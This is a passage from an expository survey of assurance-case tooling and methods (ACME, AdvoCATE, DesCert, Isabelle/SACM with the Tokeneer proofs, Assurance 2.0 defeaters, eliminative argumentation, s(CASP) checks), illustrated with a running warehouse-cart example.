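Suppose the cart's controller runs at intervals of at least 90 milliseconds, the scanner sends a reading at least every 110 milliseconds, and a message takes up to 50 milliseconds to arrive. Two silent cycles are enough, because 2 × 90 = 180, which is more than 50 + 110 = 160. If the cheaper scanner sends a reading only every 210 milliseconds, the sum becomes 50 + 210 = 260, and the controller has to wait for three cycles, because 3 × 90 = 270. The manufacturer can reuse the proof and change only the numbers.

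People have to supply those delays and intervals, and the conclusion fails if they are wrong. Radler therefore adds monitors that check them while the software runs. Shankar and colleagues note that such monitoring is often the only way to validate them.

The project was exploratory. The team applied source code analysis tools to isolated examples but did not systematically generate evidence about the module's code.

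### Generating the argument: AdvoCATE

With ACME, people usually write the argument and the tool checks the evidence that supports it. AdvoCATE, from NASA's Ames Research Center, can also generate large parts of the argument. Denney and Pai explain in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that AdvoCATE does this by combining a pattern with a table of data. A pattern is an argument with blanks, such as "Hazard ___ is mitigated" and "Safety requirement ___ holds". Each row of the table gives the text for some of the blanks and shows where the new piece belongs in the argument.

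One example comes from a small unmanned aircraft called the Swift. Its hazard table lists mechanical decoupling (parts coming apart) as a possible cause of an electrical failure, and gives two remedies, locking fasteners and a fastener check before each flight. AdvoCATE turns these entries into a claim that the engineers have managed the cause, with a branch for each remedy and a safety requirement at the end of each branch. The table also lists a switch that could stick open, but the printed extract gives no remedy for it. The generated argument therefore contains a claim about the switch with nothing beneath it, which makes the gap easy to see.

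Errors in the data also carry over into the generated argument. The requirement for locking fasteners is labelled RF.166 in the hazard table but RG.166 in both the table that AdvoCATE uses and the argument. A reader who looks for RG.166 in the extract from the hazard table will not find it.

Colleagues of Denney and Pai used this method to build a very large argument, with more than two thousand nodes covering over five hundred requirements for a model of a twin-engine airliner. Denney and Pai expect reviewing a pattern to take less effort than reviewing everything generated from it. The pattern is worth reviewing carefully, because a bad step in it will appear everywhere the tool uses the pattern.

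AdvoCATE can also turn a proof into part of the argument. In the Swift's case, one claim was that the autopilot correctly controls the ailerons, the flaps that make an aircraft roll. It takes three steps to connect this claim to a proof:

1. An engineer fills in a form that translates the claim into a formal statement about a variable in the autopilot's code.
2. AdvoCATE sends the statement to AutoCert, a tool that breaks it down into smaller statements and has an automatic theorem prover try to prove each one.
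3. AdvoCATE converts the results into GSN, so that a reviewer can see each smaller statement and the proof that supports it.

The generated argument also claims that the formal statement means the same as the original and that the engineer chose the right variable. AutoCert cannot prove these claims, so people have to support them. In DesCert, a similar claim would have prompted someone to compare the battery property as written in words with its formal version, which fixed the level at 19.

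When the requirements or the code change, engineers can regenerate the argument, but if a safety claim changes, someone has to translate the new claim by hand. Wei and colleagues, who built a competing tool, also point out that AdvoCATE cannot evaluate the engineering files an argument refers to, whereas ACME can.

| Design | What tools generate | What the design links | What people must supply |
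|---|---|---|---|
| ACME | Results of rules and proof checks | Each GSN solution to a file and a rule | The argument, rules, proofs and input data |
| Evidential Tool Bus | Results from the attached tools | Different verification tools to one case | The choice of tools, and questions whose answers fit together |
| DesCert | Tests, models, analyses and records of how tools made them | Requirements to tests, properties and results | Requirements, formal properties, timing limits and the meaning of reported gaps |
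| AdvoCATE | Argument structure, including parts based on proofs | Hazards to requirements, and claims to proofs | Patterns, hazard data and support for the translation of claims |

### Why trust a tool's output?

A bug in a verification tool can produce false evidence. Aviation deals with this through tool qualification, whose guidelines are in DO-330. To qualify a tool, its users have to show that it works correctly for the job they give it, so that they can rely on its output without checking every result another way.

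Shankar and colleagues wrote that rigorously qualifying their tools under DO-330 would have been extremely costly and would have distracted them from their research. Of all the tools in DesCert, only HiLiTE, a Honeywell program that generates tests, had been qualified. The team had also not yet certified the translation from CLEAR to Sally. If that translation is wrong, Sally can correctly prove something about a model that does not match the requirements.

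Even a qualified tool checks only what its user specifies. Qualifying Sally would have given reviewers more reason to believe that the module responds properly at a battery level of 19, but no information about a level of 18.

Shankar and colleagues see an advantage in tools that many projects share. If a tool's developers claim that it never misses a certain kind of error, a single miss on any project disproves the claim. Each new user therefore tests the claim again, and the projects can share the work of establishing that the tool works. Tools can also find errors in each other. The DesCert team used a program called the Checker Framework to examine BeepBeep 3, the software that monitored their drone's safety. It found a function declared in one file as always returning a result but defined in another to return nothing. The team reported this and other flaws to BeepBeep's developers.

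Reviewers also need to know what kind of result a tool gives. DesCert's Daikon suggests properties that held every time a program was observed running, but these may not hold on the next run. SeaHorn analyses code without running it. One of its modes finds bugs well but considers only a limited number of passes through each loop. Another mode, Crab, can prove that an error will never occur, but it raises many false alarms. In five widely used programs, Crab proved that about 60% of the memory accesses that needed checking could not fail in one particular way. The other 40% may be safe too, so a reviewer should not count them as errors.

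A different way to gain trust is to have a second program check an analysis tool's result. The tool can produce a certificate, which lists a fact it has inferred for each point in the analyzed program. The checker then confirms that each fact follows from the facts at the points just before it.

For example, part of the cart's program might set the speed to 0 and then run a loop that adds 1 while the speed is below 5. The analysis tool reports that the speed is always between 0 and 5 at the start of the loop. The program can reach that point either from the beginning, when the speed is 0, or from the previous pass, when the speed was at most 4 and has just gone up by 1. The claim holds in both cases, so the checker accepts it without running the loop. If a bug made the analysis tool report that the speed never exceeds 4, the claim would fail in the second case and the checker would reject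 the certificate.

Finding the right facts can be hard, but checking them is much easier, so the checker can be a small program. Reviewers then have to trust the checker instead of the tool that found the facts. By 2022, Shankar and colleagues had worked out this approach but had not yet built a prototype.

Finally, reviewers can look at a result's provenance. DesCert stores it in a database that records which person or tool produced each item, in what activity and from which inputs. The sample record for Randoop, a program that generates tests automatically, includes the version of the code, the time limit of 30 seconds and every other setting. With a time limit, Randoop may produce different tests on each run, so rerunning it with the same settings may not reproduce the evidence.

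The sample record lists 885 tests, none of which revealed an error. But its settings include "no-error-revealing-tests:true", which tells Randoop to leave out any tests that reveal errors, so the zero may reflect the setting and not the quality of the code. A reviewer could notice this problem from the record alone, but a program that only checked whether the number of errors was zero would accept the record.

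## What can a proof checker establish about an assurance case?

ACME keeps an assurance case in its own files and sends only the proofs to Isabelle. Isabelle/SACM puts the argument into Isabelle as well, so one program checks the proofs, the structure of the argument and the links between them. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) tests this approach on the security case for Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area.

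### An assurance case as a checked document

An Isabelle file consists of commands. One might define a function, and another might state and prove a theorem. When someone edits the file, Isabelle reruns the changed commands and everything that depends on them, marking errors while the person is typing.

Isabelle/SACM adds a command for each main type of SACM element. In simplified form, part of the warehouse cart's case would look like this:

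```
Claim G1      "The cart is acceptably safe to operate in the warehouse"
Claim G2      "The design eliminates hazard H1"
Claim G3      "Hazard H2 occurs no more than once in a million hours"
Inference I1  source: G2, G3   target: G1
Artifact Sn1  "Proof about the control program (theorem cart_stops)"
Evidence E1   source: Sn1      target: G2
```

Other commands record provenance.

The names after "source" and "target" are links, and so is "cart_stops". Isabelle checks that each link refers to something that exists and has the right type. If an engineer misspells G3, Isabelle reports an error. It also reports an error if the engineer lists Sn1 as a premise of the inference, because an inference can connect only claims and other assertions. If I1 fails, every command that refers to it also fails.

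This helps when the design changes, because Isabelle reruns the proof instead of relying on version numbers. If a change to the model of the control program breaks the proof of "cart_stops", the link from Sn1 fails and then the evidence link E1 fails too.

However, these tests do not check whether a cited theorem supports the claim. Isabelle's library includes a theorem that everything is equal to itself. An engineer could cite it as evidence that the design eliminates hazard H1, and Isabelle would accept the link because the cited item exists and is a theorem.

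Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* that they kept the argument outside Isabelle's logic because the logic could not express informal reasoning and explanation. A claim is therefore text that may link to formal definitions. Isabelle applies strict logical rules inside a proof, but it treats an inference between two claims as a labelled connection.

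Translating a GSN diagram into these commands is much like translating it into SACM. Each module of the diagram becomes an Isabelle file, and its goals and arrows become commands. Foster and colleagues drew the Tokeneer case in ACME and translated it by hand, but they were working on a program to automate the translation.

### The Tokeneer door

Praxis High Integrity Systems and SPRE developed Tokeneer, and independent assessors placed it at level 5 of seven in the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. Researchers still use Tokeneer to test new methods.

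A visitor presents a token, a card holding three digital certificates that give the visitor's identity, clearance level and fingerprint template. The station checks the certificates, compares the visitor's fingerprint with the template, and unlocks the door once the visitor removes the token. It also writes an authorisation certificate to the token, which lets the visitor skip the fingerprint check on a later visit. An administrator with the guard role can unlock the door by command.

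Praxis wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and argued semi-formally that it met six security requirements. The most challenging to prove, SFR1, sets the conditions for an unlocked latch. Whenever the latch is unlocked, the station must possess a user token or an administrator's token. The user token must meet one of two conditions:

- it has a valid authorisation certificate; or
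- it has valid identity, privilege and fingerprint certificates, and the station has successfully matched the user's finger to the template.

If the user token meets neither condition, the administrator's token must have a valid authorisation certificate with the role of guard.

Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle. Their model has 60 state variables, 38 operations and 30 invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. They proved SFR1 and two simpler requirements, SFR3 and SFR6. The 2019 paper had covered only the part of SFR1 about ordinary users.

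### How the proof of SFR1 works

The proof starts from the event that matters, the latch changing from locked to unlocked, and works backwards. For any operation, Isabelle can calculate the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the operation to end with the latch unlocked. There are two possibilities:

- The station has accepted a visitor and is waiting for the visitor to remove the token, and the token is now gone.
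- The station is waiting for an administrator's command, an administrator's token is present, and the administrator has chosen to override the lock.

Neither possibility mentions a fingerprint or a guard, so SFR1 does not follow from them alone. The link comes from the invariants. One of them is that whenever the station is waiting for the visitor to remove the token, it has either matched a fingerprint or found a valid authorisation certificate. Others ensure that an administrator's role matches the role on the token, and that only a guard can choose to override the lock. The theorem therefore has this form:

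(invariants hold) and (latch was locked) and (weakest precondition for unlocking) ⇒ (valid user token and fingerprint) or (valid authorisation certificate) or (guard present)

The invariants are necessary because a prover considers every combination of values the variables could have, including those the real station never reaches. In one such state, the station is waiting for the visitor to remove the token although nobody has scanned a finger. The door would open from that state, so the proof would fail unless an invariant ruled the state out.

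Foster and colleagues had to show that the operations preserve the invariants, meaning that if the invariants are true before an operation, they are true afterwards. Isabelle proved this automatically for 32 user-entry and administrative operations. To conclude that the invariants always hold, one must also show that they are true when the station starts up and that the remaining operations, such as enrolling a new station, preserve them.

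### What was missing from the original specification

The attempt at a full proof showed that the original specification lacked some invariants and that others were too weak. The invariant about fingerprints and the one that matches an administrator's role to the token were both missing, and Isabelle could not prove SFR1 without them.

Praxis knew about the gaps. Its developers wrote that adding the invariants "will add little to the assurance of correctness, and is very time consuming", but that they would add them if they needed a higher assurance level. Foster and colleagues agree that the gaps did not make the specification wrong. The station could still have kept intruders out, but its documents did not contain everything needed to prove it. Proof tools had since improved enough to make the extra work practical.

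The discovery shows that a checker can expose an assumption that a careful human argument leaves unstated. A reader who knows how the station works will assume that it scans a finger before it accepts a visitor, and may not notice that the argument depends on this. Isabelle does not supply missing assumptions, whether an engineer, an automatic prover or a language model wrote the proof.

### The formalisation pattern

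SFR1 is a requirement in English about a door, but the theorem is about variables in a model. Foster and colleagues connect the two with the formalisation pattern, which they adapted from Denney and Pai. It divides the claim that a system meets a requirement into three smaller claims:

| Claim | Who or what can establish it |
|---|---|
| The formal model is a valid description of the system | People, by review and testing |
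| The formal requirement means the same as the plain one | People, by review |
| The model satisfies the formal requirement | Isabelle, by proof |

The published code for SFR1 has a claim that the formal requirement is valid, but declares it "assumed". The corresponding diagram shows this claim as a justification, which would normally become "axiomatic" in SACM. Declaring it "assumed" is more helpful to reviewers, because a query for assumed claims will find it. The code has no separate claim that the model is valid, although the 2019 version had one.

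The assumption deserves a careful review, because the plain and formal requirements differ in all three cases that Isabelle proved:

| Requirement | In plain words | Formal version | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR1 | While the latch is unlocked, the station must possess a suitable token | When the latch changes from locked to unlocked, the last user token was suitable, or a guard is present | Does the station "possess" a token that the visitor has just removed? |
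| SFR3 | An alarm sounds whenever the door or latch is insecure | The alarm is on if the latch is locked, the door is open and a time limit has passed | Is it acceptable for the door to stand open until the time limit? |
| SFR6 | Only while an administrator is logged on can the configuration change or the station write to the floppy disk | While no administrator's token is present, no operation changes the configuration or the disk | What if someone has inserted a token but not logged on? |

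These differences may all be harmless. For SFR6, other rules in the model prevent anyone from updating the configuration without an administrator's role, but the theorem covers only the case with no token. For SFR1, the station keeps the data from the last token, which is probably what the requirement was meant to describe. Isabelle cannot confirm this, because the requirement's intended meaning is not in the model.

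Whether the model accurately represents the station is a separate question. In the proof of SFR3, "alarm" is a variable in the station's memory. The published model's update operation copies the latch and display settings to the physical devices, but not the alarm setting. The theorem therefore shows that the station records an alarm, but a reviewer needs another reason to believe that anyone would hear it.

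The proofs also concern only the specification, since Foster and colleagues did not formally connect their model to the detailed design or the code. They report that Woodcock and colleagues found defects in the program and weaknesses in the design when they tested Tokeneer in unusual situations. A possible remedy for one weakness was to check people's identity on both sides of the entrance. A proof of SFR1 could not reveal this weakness, because SFR1 does not require such a check.

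### Vacuous truth

SFR2 requires that when the station unlocks the door automatically, the time is close to the visitor's permitted entry period. Praxis had proposed a formal version about a single operation followed by an update of the latch and display. That version would have been easy to prove even for a station that behaved badly, because the station's internal clock does not change during that sequence. Only a separate polling operation reads the time, so any condition on the time that holds at the start also holds at the end.

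Logicians call a statement vacuously true if it holds only because no case could contradict it. "Every unicorn in the warehouse wears a helmet" is vacuously true, and so is "no unicorn in the warehouse wears a helmet". A proof of SFR2 would have had a similar defect, because the model contained no case in which time had passed.

Suppose a visitor may enter until 18:00 and the station checks this at 17:59, but the visitor doesn't remove the token until 18:20. SFR2 is supposed to limit such delays, and a proof that holds the clock fixed cannot show that the system meets it. Foster and colleagues recognised the problem and did not claim to have verified SFR2. A useful proof would have to include the polling operation and more complex invariants about time.

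Isabelle would not have warned them, because a vacuous proof is still correct. The cart's manufacturer could make the same mistake with Sn1, the proof that the control program orders a stop whenever the scanner reports an obstacle. If the scanner never reported anything in the model because of an error, the theorem would be true even for a program that never stopped the cart.

Engineers can look for this mistake by using a tool to find a run of the model in which the scanner reports an obstacle. They can also try to prove something absurd, such as that the cart speeds up whenever the scanner reports an obstacle. If that proof succeeds as well, the scanner in the model probably never reports one.

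But vacuity is not always a mistake. In the Tokeneer model, the operation that updates the configuration can run only when an administrator's token is present. The proof of SFR6 assumes that there is no such token, so the operation never runs and changes nothing, which is what SFR6 is meant to ensure. A tool can find out whether a condition ever occurs, but if it never does, someone who understands the requirement has to decide whether that is a mistake.

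### An inference that runs backwards

The published Tokeneer case also contains what looks like a mistake in the argument itself. In the diagram for SFR1, the top claim is that the station satisfies the requirement. Below it is a smaller claim that Isabelle can verify the formal version, and below that is the proof. The reasoning should run upwards, from the proof to the smaller claim to the top claim. In simplified form, the code that connects the two claims is:

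```
Inference SFR1_S1
    source: SFR1_Formalisation   (the station satisfies SFR1)
    target: FSFR1_Verified       (the formal version can be verified)
```

In SACM, the source of an inference is the premise and the target is the conclusion. Nemouchi and colleagues state the same rule for Isabelle/SACM, and their code follows it, with the smaller claims as the source and the top claim as the target. The 2020 code reverses the two. Read literally, its premise is that the station satisfies SFR1, and its conclusion is that the formal version can be verified.

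The accompanying text also calls the top claim a premise and the smaller claim the conclusion, so the error is more than a misprint in one line. GSN arrows run the opposite way from SACM links, so anyone who translates a diagram by hand has to reverse them, which may have caused the error.

Foster and colleagues report that Isabelle issued no errors for this code. This is expected, because both claims exist and an inference may connect any claim to any other. The case is well-formed, but this step reverses its premise and conclusion. The theorem about SFR1 is unaffected, since the mistake is in the argument that uses it.

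A different structural check could have found the problem. In the published code, no inference or evidence link has the top claim as its target, so a query for unsupported claims would list it. But if the top claim had been linked to some irrelevant evidence, the query would have missed the mistake, and only a reader who understood both claims would have noticed that the inference made no sense.

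### Should the whole argument be formal?

One response is to put the argument into logic too, so that a prover can check each step from premises to conclusion. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, proposed doing this wherever the argument allows it. Real safety cases are very large, and he doubts that a reviewer would notice a small change that made a sound case unsound. The individual steps are usually simple enough for automatic provers to check, which leaves reviewers more time for questions that need expertise.

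He demonstrated the idea on a short case by Holloway about a control system with three hazards. The main rule is roughly:

(the safety claim suits the system and its context) and (the system handles every hazard) ⇒ the system is safe

Another rule states that if reviewers approve the hazard analysis, then H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards. Reviewers record their approval by adding a statement to the file. PVS, a proof assistant, can then derive that the system is safe and list every approval that the conclusion depends on. For the warehouse cart, the list would include the approval of the hazard log. If a reviewer approved it without thinking of battery fires, PVS would still derive that the cart was safe.

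Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, distinguishes two kinds of doubt. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and a prover can largely remove it. Epistemic doubt is about whether the premises are accurate and complete, and people have to deal with it.

He adds a possible exception, called a defeater, to each premise. "The hazard log is complete" becomes "unless there is a defeater, the hazard log is complete". A reviewer who doubts the premise can assume the defeater holds and check whether the prover can still derive that the system is safe.

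In his example, reviewers worry that hazards H2 and H3 could occur together, so the developers add a joint hazard, H23. The discussion then goes as follows:

1. The developers argue that the system handles H23 because it handles H2 and H3 separately. The reviewers doubt this and turn on the defeater, and the proof of safety fails.
2. The developers add a second argument, that a similar system has handled the same problem in the past. The proof succeeds again.
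3. The reviewers doubt that the two systems are similar enough. They turn on the defeater for this argument too, and the proof fails.
4. The developers reply that the two arguments are independent and together are strong enough. The reviewers agree, and replace their two settings with a rule that at most one of the defeaters is true. The proof succeeds.

The prover shows exactly what the conclusion depends on at each stage. In the last step, though, it only derives what follows from the reviewers' decision that at most one of the two arguments is faulty, which is that at least one is sound and so the system handles H23. Whether both could be faulty is the most important question in the discussion, and the reviewers answered it themselves.

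### Does formal logic solve a real problem?

In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution In Search of a Problem?*, Graydon doubts that the benefits of formal arguments justify their costs. He surveyed twenty papers that proposed making all or part of an assurance argument formal, and found that none had substantial evidence of a benefit. He credits only Rushby with acknowledging that the benefit was still a hypothesis. Rushby had written in 2010 that the value of checking depends on whether faulty logic is a significant danger in real safety cases, and had called for experiments.

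Graydon's main objection relies on the difference between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's form, which a program can detect even if meaningless symbols replace all the words. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. In his example, a Prolog program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river from the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. The argument's form is valid, but the two premises use "bank" in different senses.

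Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three of the industrial safety cases they examined. Rushby cites the study as a sign that human review is unreliable. Graydon re-examined the results, which list 45 fallacies of seven kinds. The most common were reasons that did not suit the claim (16) and ambiguous language (10). None of the seven kinds is strictly formal, so a proof checker would not necessarily have caught any of them. For instance, an engineer could write a rule that if the code has passed its review and its unit tests, it will meet its deadlines, and a prover would apply that rule without flagging an error.

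The study does support Rushby on one point, since each of its two reviewers missed fallacies that the other noticed. This shows that human reviewers make mistakes, but not that a prover would catch the fallacies they miss.

When Rushby began to formalise Holloway's case in more detail, he noticed that a paragraph about how rigorously the developers had built the software did not connect to the rest of the argument. Several people could have read the prose without seeing this gap. However, Rushby found it while writing the formal version, before the prover had checked anything. Some of the benefit of formalising an argument may therefore come from restating it carefully, which engineers could also do in English.

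Formal arguments can also be hard for readers to understand. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all use assurance cases, and many of them have never studied formal logic. Graydon points out that a formal argument could make a system less safe if it causes more misunderstandings than the checker prevents. He suggests measuring this, for example by testing how quickly and accurately people from different professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument. Rushby answers that readers can learn by experimenting with the switches, and that he wants formal logic to support notations such as GSN, not replace them.

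### Formal evidence in an informal argument

Foster and colleagues at York take a position between the two. They accept that assurance cases are mainly for people to read, and that people have to validate formal models informally. They therefore use formal proof for the evidence and leave the argument in ordinary language, with checked links between them. This keeps the argument readable, at least for people who see it as a diagram, but it leaves out the check that Rushby wanted, which is why a reversed inference could pass.

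Rushby has since moved closer to this position. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write claims in ordinary language, do complex proofs outside the case, and cite the results as evidence. But they are stricter than the York researchers about the steps between claims, requiring that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. They consider a step that is merely persuasive to be either wrong or missing a claim.

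In the cart's case, the step from G2 and G3 to G1 would need a "side-claim" that H1 and H2 are the only hazards, which is the same as assumption A1. The developers could leave it as an explicit assumption or support it with evidence of a diligent hazard analysis, and reviewers could challenge it with a defeater.

Bloomfield and Rushby can then check an argument's logic by checking its structure. The argument must be connected and have a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or an assumption. The reversed Tokeneer inference would break that last rule, because the claim that the station satisfies SFR1 has nothing beneath it. Checking the structure is enough only if each larger claim follows from the smaller ones. To support this, the developers have to write a justification for every step, and a person has to judge whether it is convincing.

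## Can software find the gaps in an argument?

A proof checker can catch a step that breaks the rules of logic. But most flaws reviewers have found in real safety cases depend on what the words mean. Finding those flaws requires a search for defeaters. Several groups have tried to make this search more systematic and to automate parts of it.

### Two ways for a claim to fail

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For example, both of the cart's clamps share a power cable, so the load falls more often than G3 allows.

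An undercutting defeater is a reason to believe that the evidence does not establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example from software testing. Testers need an oracle, a means of deciding whether each test result is correct. Suppose the only evidence for the oracle is that it worked well on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle may accept results that are now wrong, so its past performance is no longer a good reason to trust it, even though nobody has shown that it is faulty.

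Better evidence may be enough to answer an undercutting defeater, but if a rebutting defeater is correct, the developers have to change the system or the claim.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, reports the 45 fallacies that Graydon later re-examined. Two reviewers separately read three published safety cases: one for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, a preliminary one for the whole of European airspace, and one for a Swiss radioactive waste store.

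| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

One claim in the separation case was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Three of the four premises below this claim were merely that someone had specified parts of the training. One argument in the airspace case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. It left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

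The reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies, partly because reviewer A stopped marking an error that the separation case repeated, while reviewer B marked it every time. In the airspace case, reviewer B found eight fallacies, including four of the ten that reviewer A found, or 40%. If B found the same share of all the fallacies there, the total would be 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20, including about six that neither reviewer found. The true number could well be higher, because two people are most likely to agree on the obvious fallacies.

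The sample is small, and the reviewers chose cases they could follow without expert knowledge. They also judged only the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Still, the results suggest that one careful reading is not enough. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) tried to automate such reviews because manual ones need expensive expertise.

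### Assurance 2.0: making gaps easier to see

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, tries to prevent some fallacies by limiting how people can build an argument. It allows only five types of step:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a design with the finished program.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise.
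- Calculation works out a value from other values.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence.

Many steps also need a side-claim, such as that H1 and H2 are the cart's only hazards. In the airspace case, splitting the claim by region would have required a side-claim that nothing dangerous happens between regions. Having to write that down might well have made the author think of handovers.

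Steps should be deductive wherever possible, but early in a project they often cannot be. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a tool could then add the side-claim "something missing here", with no evidence beneath it, as a reminder to return to the step.

They assess evidence separately from the logic, by asking whether it can distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure they use, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for codebreaking, is:

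weight = log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

Suppose the claim is that a system is reliable, and the evidence is that it passed 1,000 tests. Almost any system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if nobody counts the failures. The evidence is therefore almost as probable if the system is unreliable as if it is reliable, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the weight is close to 0. "It passed 1,000 tests without a failure" carries more weight, because an unreliable system would probably have failed at least one. Rough judgements such as "low" and "high" are usually enough for this purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate numerical confidence only after they have judged the argument sound.

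An argument is finished when it is indefeasible, meaning that the developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts can stay if someone has examined and consciously accepted them.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how software should track these doubts. When a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. If an investigation refutes the defeater, the claims become supported again. If it confirms the defeater, they stay unsupported until the developers fix the problem or accept it as a residual doubt. The top claim is then unsupported rather than false, because a failed argument that the cart is safe does not prove that it is dangerous.

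The software can apply these rules without interpreting the claims. It treats every defeater as relevant, so a reviewer who attaches an irrelevant one will block the top claim.

Indefeasibility also depends on what people can think of. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby says that, realistically, the standard is met when we cannot imagine new information that would change our minds. He calls this a criterion for justification, not knowledge, because knowing the truth would require omniscience. New threats can emerge after a system goes into service, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends having a way to investigate new defeaters quickly, starting with the most significant.

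### Counting the doubts removed

In eliminative argumentation, evidence is useful only if it removes a reason for doubt. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply the idea to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. The researchers then list reasons why this evidence might not be good enough:

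| Evidence | Reason for doubt | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The experts reviewed an out-of-date design | Yes |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Yes |
| Logs | The logs are inaccurate | Yes |
| Logs | There were too few trials to reveal an ambiguity | Yes |
| Logs | The users were not typical | No |
| Logs | The conditions of use were not typical | No |

They write the result as 4|6 and read it as "four out of six". It is a count, not a 67% probability that the claim is true.

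The count alone is not very informative. It would be 4|6 whether the last two doubts were trivial or fatal, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not define how much confidence each removed doubt adds. A team that never thought of the last two doubts would score 4|4, or total confidence, with the same evidence. Goodenough and his colleagues are more interested in the doubts that remain, because knowing them lets someone decide whether to test the keypad with more typical users.

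### Turning a case into a logic program

Someone has to raise doubts before anyone can count them or track their effects. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) try to have software find some of these doubts. They use s(CASP), an engine that runs logic programs, which are sets of facts and rules. The engine works backwards from a question to find out whether the facts and rules imply an answer.

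The analysis has four steps:

1. For each statement in the case, the author records an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is being fit for purpose. A language model can suggest these entries, but only to a limited extent.
2. A plug-in for the editing tool translates the case. Evidence becomes facts, steps in the argument become rules, and the top claim becomes a question.
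3. People write further rules about what a good case should contain.
4. The engine checks the case against the rules and explains each result. If it cannot prove the top claim, it can run the opposite question to find out why.

Murugesan and colleagues check for six properties:

| Property | What the engine looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indefeasibly justified | A proof of the top claim with no unresolved defeaters | The drone's software is fit for purpose |
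| Correct use of theories | Everything that a reusable argument requires | An argument about static analysis has all its parts |
| Consistency | Properties that cannot both be true | "No vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | All the support that a type of claim needs | The software meets its intent, is correct and is harmless |
| Completeness | A property that every object of one type should have | Every assessment is complete |
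| Harmony of theories | Reusable arguments that conflict | Two arguments assume different levels of criticality |

Their case study was ArduCopter, the drone software that the DesCert team also used. The completeness check found that the case did not record the security assessment as complete. Some of the other published results only illustrate what an error would look like, such as a case that lacks the claim that the software is harmless. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in aviation and nuclear power, but they do not report how many gaps the engine found or missed, or how many false alarms it raised. The study therefore shows that the method can work, but not how well.

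### A conflict between two good claims

An invented example with three claims shows what the engine can do. One team argues that the warehouse cart will not hit anyone because people are not allowed in the aisles. Another argues that the load will not fall because a worker walks beside the cart and watches it. Both claims support the top claim that the cart is safe. In simplified form, the program is:

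```
safe(cart, aisles)         :- people_excluded(aisles), load_watched(cart, aisles).
people_excluded(aisles)    :- access_rules.
load_watched(cart, aisles) :- staff_rota.
access_rules.
staff_rota.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". The last two lines record that the supporting documents exist. When someone asks whether the cart is safe, the engine finds both documents, derives both smaller claims and returns yes.

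Now someone adds a consistency rule:

```
:- people_excluded(E), load_watched(X, E).
```

This means no place E can both exclude people and have someone watching a load X there. The engine tries "aisles" for E and "cart" for X, finds that both conditions hold, and reports a conflict. Each team could have checked its own part of the argument carefully and still missed the conflict.

The engine can also find missing support. If there is no staff rota, it cannot prove that anyone watches the load, so it cannot prove that the cart is safe. When asked the opposite question, the engine traces this failure to the missing rota. The conflict also disappears from the results, because the engine can no longer derive both claims. Adding a rota will bring the conflict back, so the checks need to run again after every repair.

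The engine found the conflict only because somebody had written the rule and both teams used the word "aisles". If the second team had written "picking_route" for the same place, the rule would not have matched, so checking that teams use the same names can matter as much as checking the logic.

### A catalogue of real defeaters

Studying other people's assurance cases is one way to think of more rules or doubts. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched twenty years of literature. Many papers contained parts of assurance cases but no defeaters, and the final sample was six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of the team's own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently labelled the defeaters, then agreed on seven categories.

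| Category | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery is new, so the flight will succeed |
| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |
| Structure | There is no backup transmitter |
| Adversaries | Someone deliberately jams the signal |
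| Uncertainty | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

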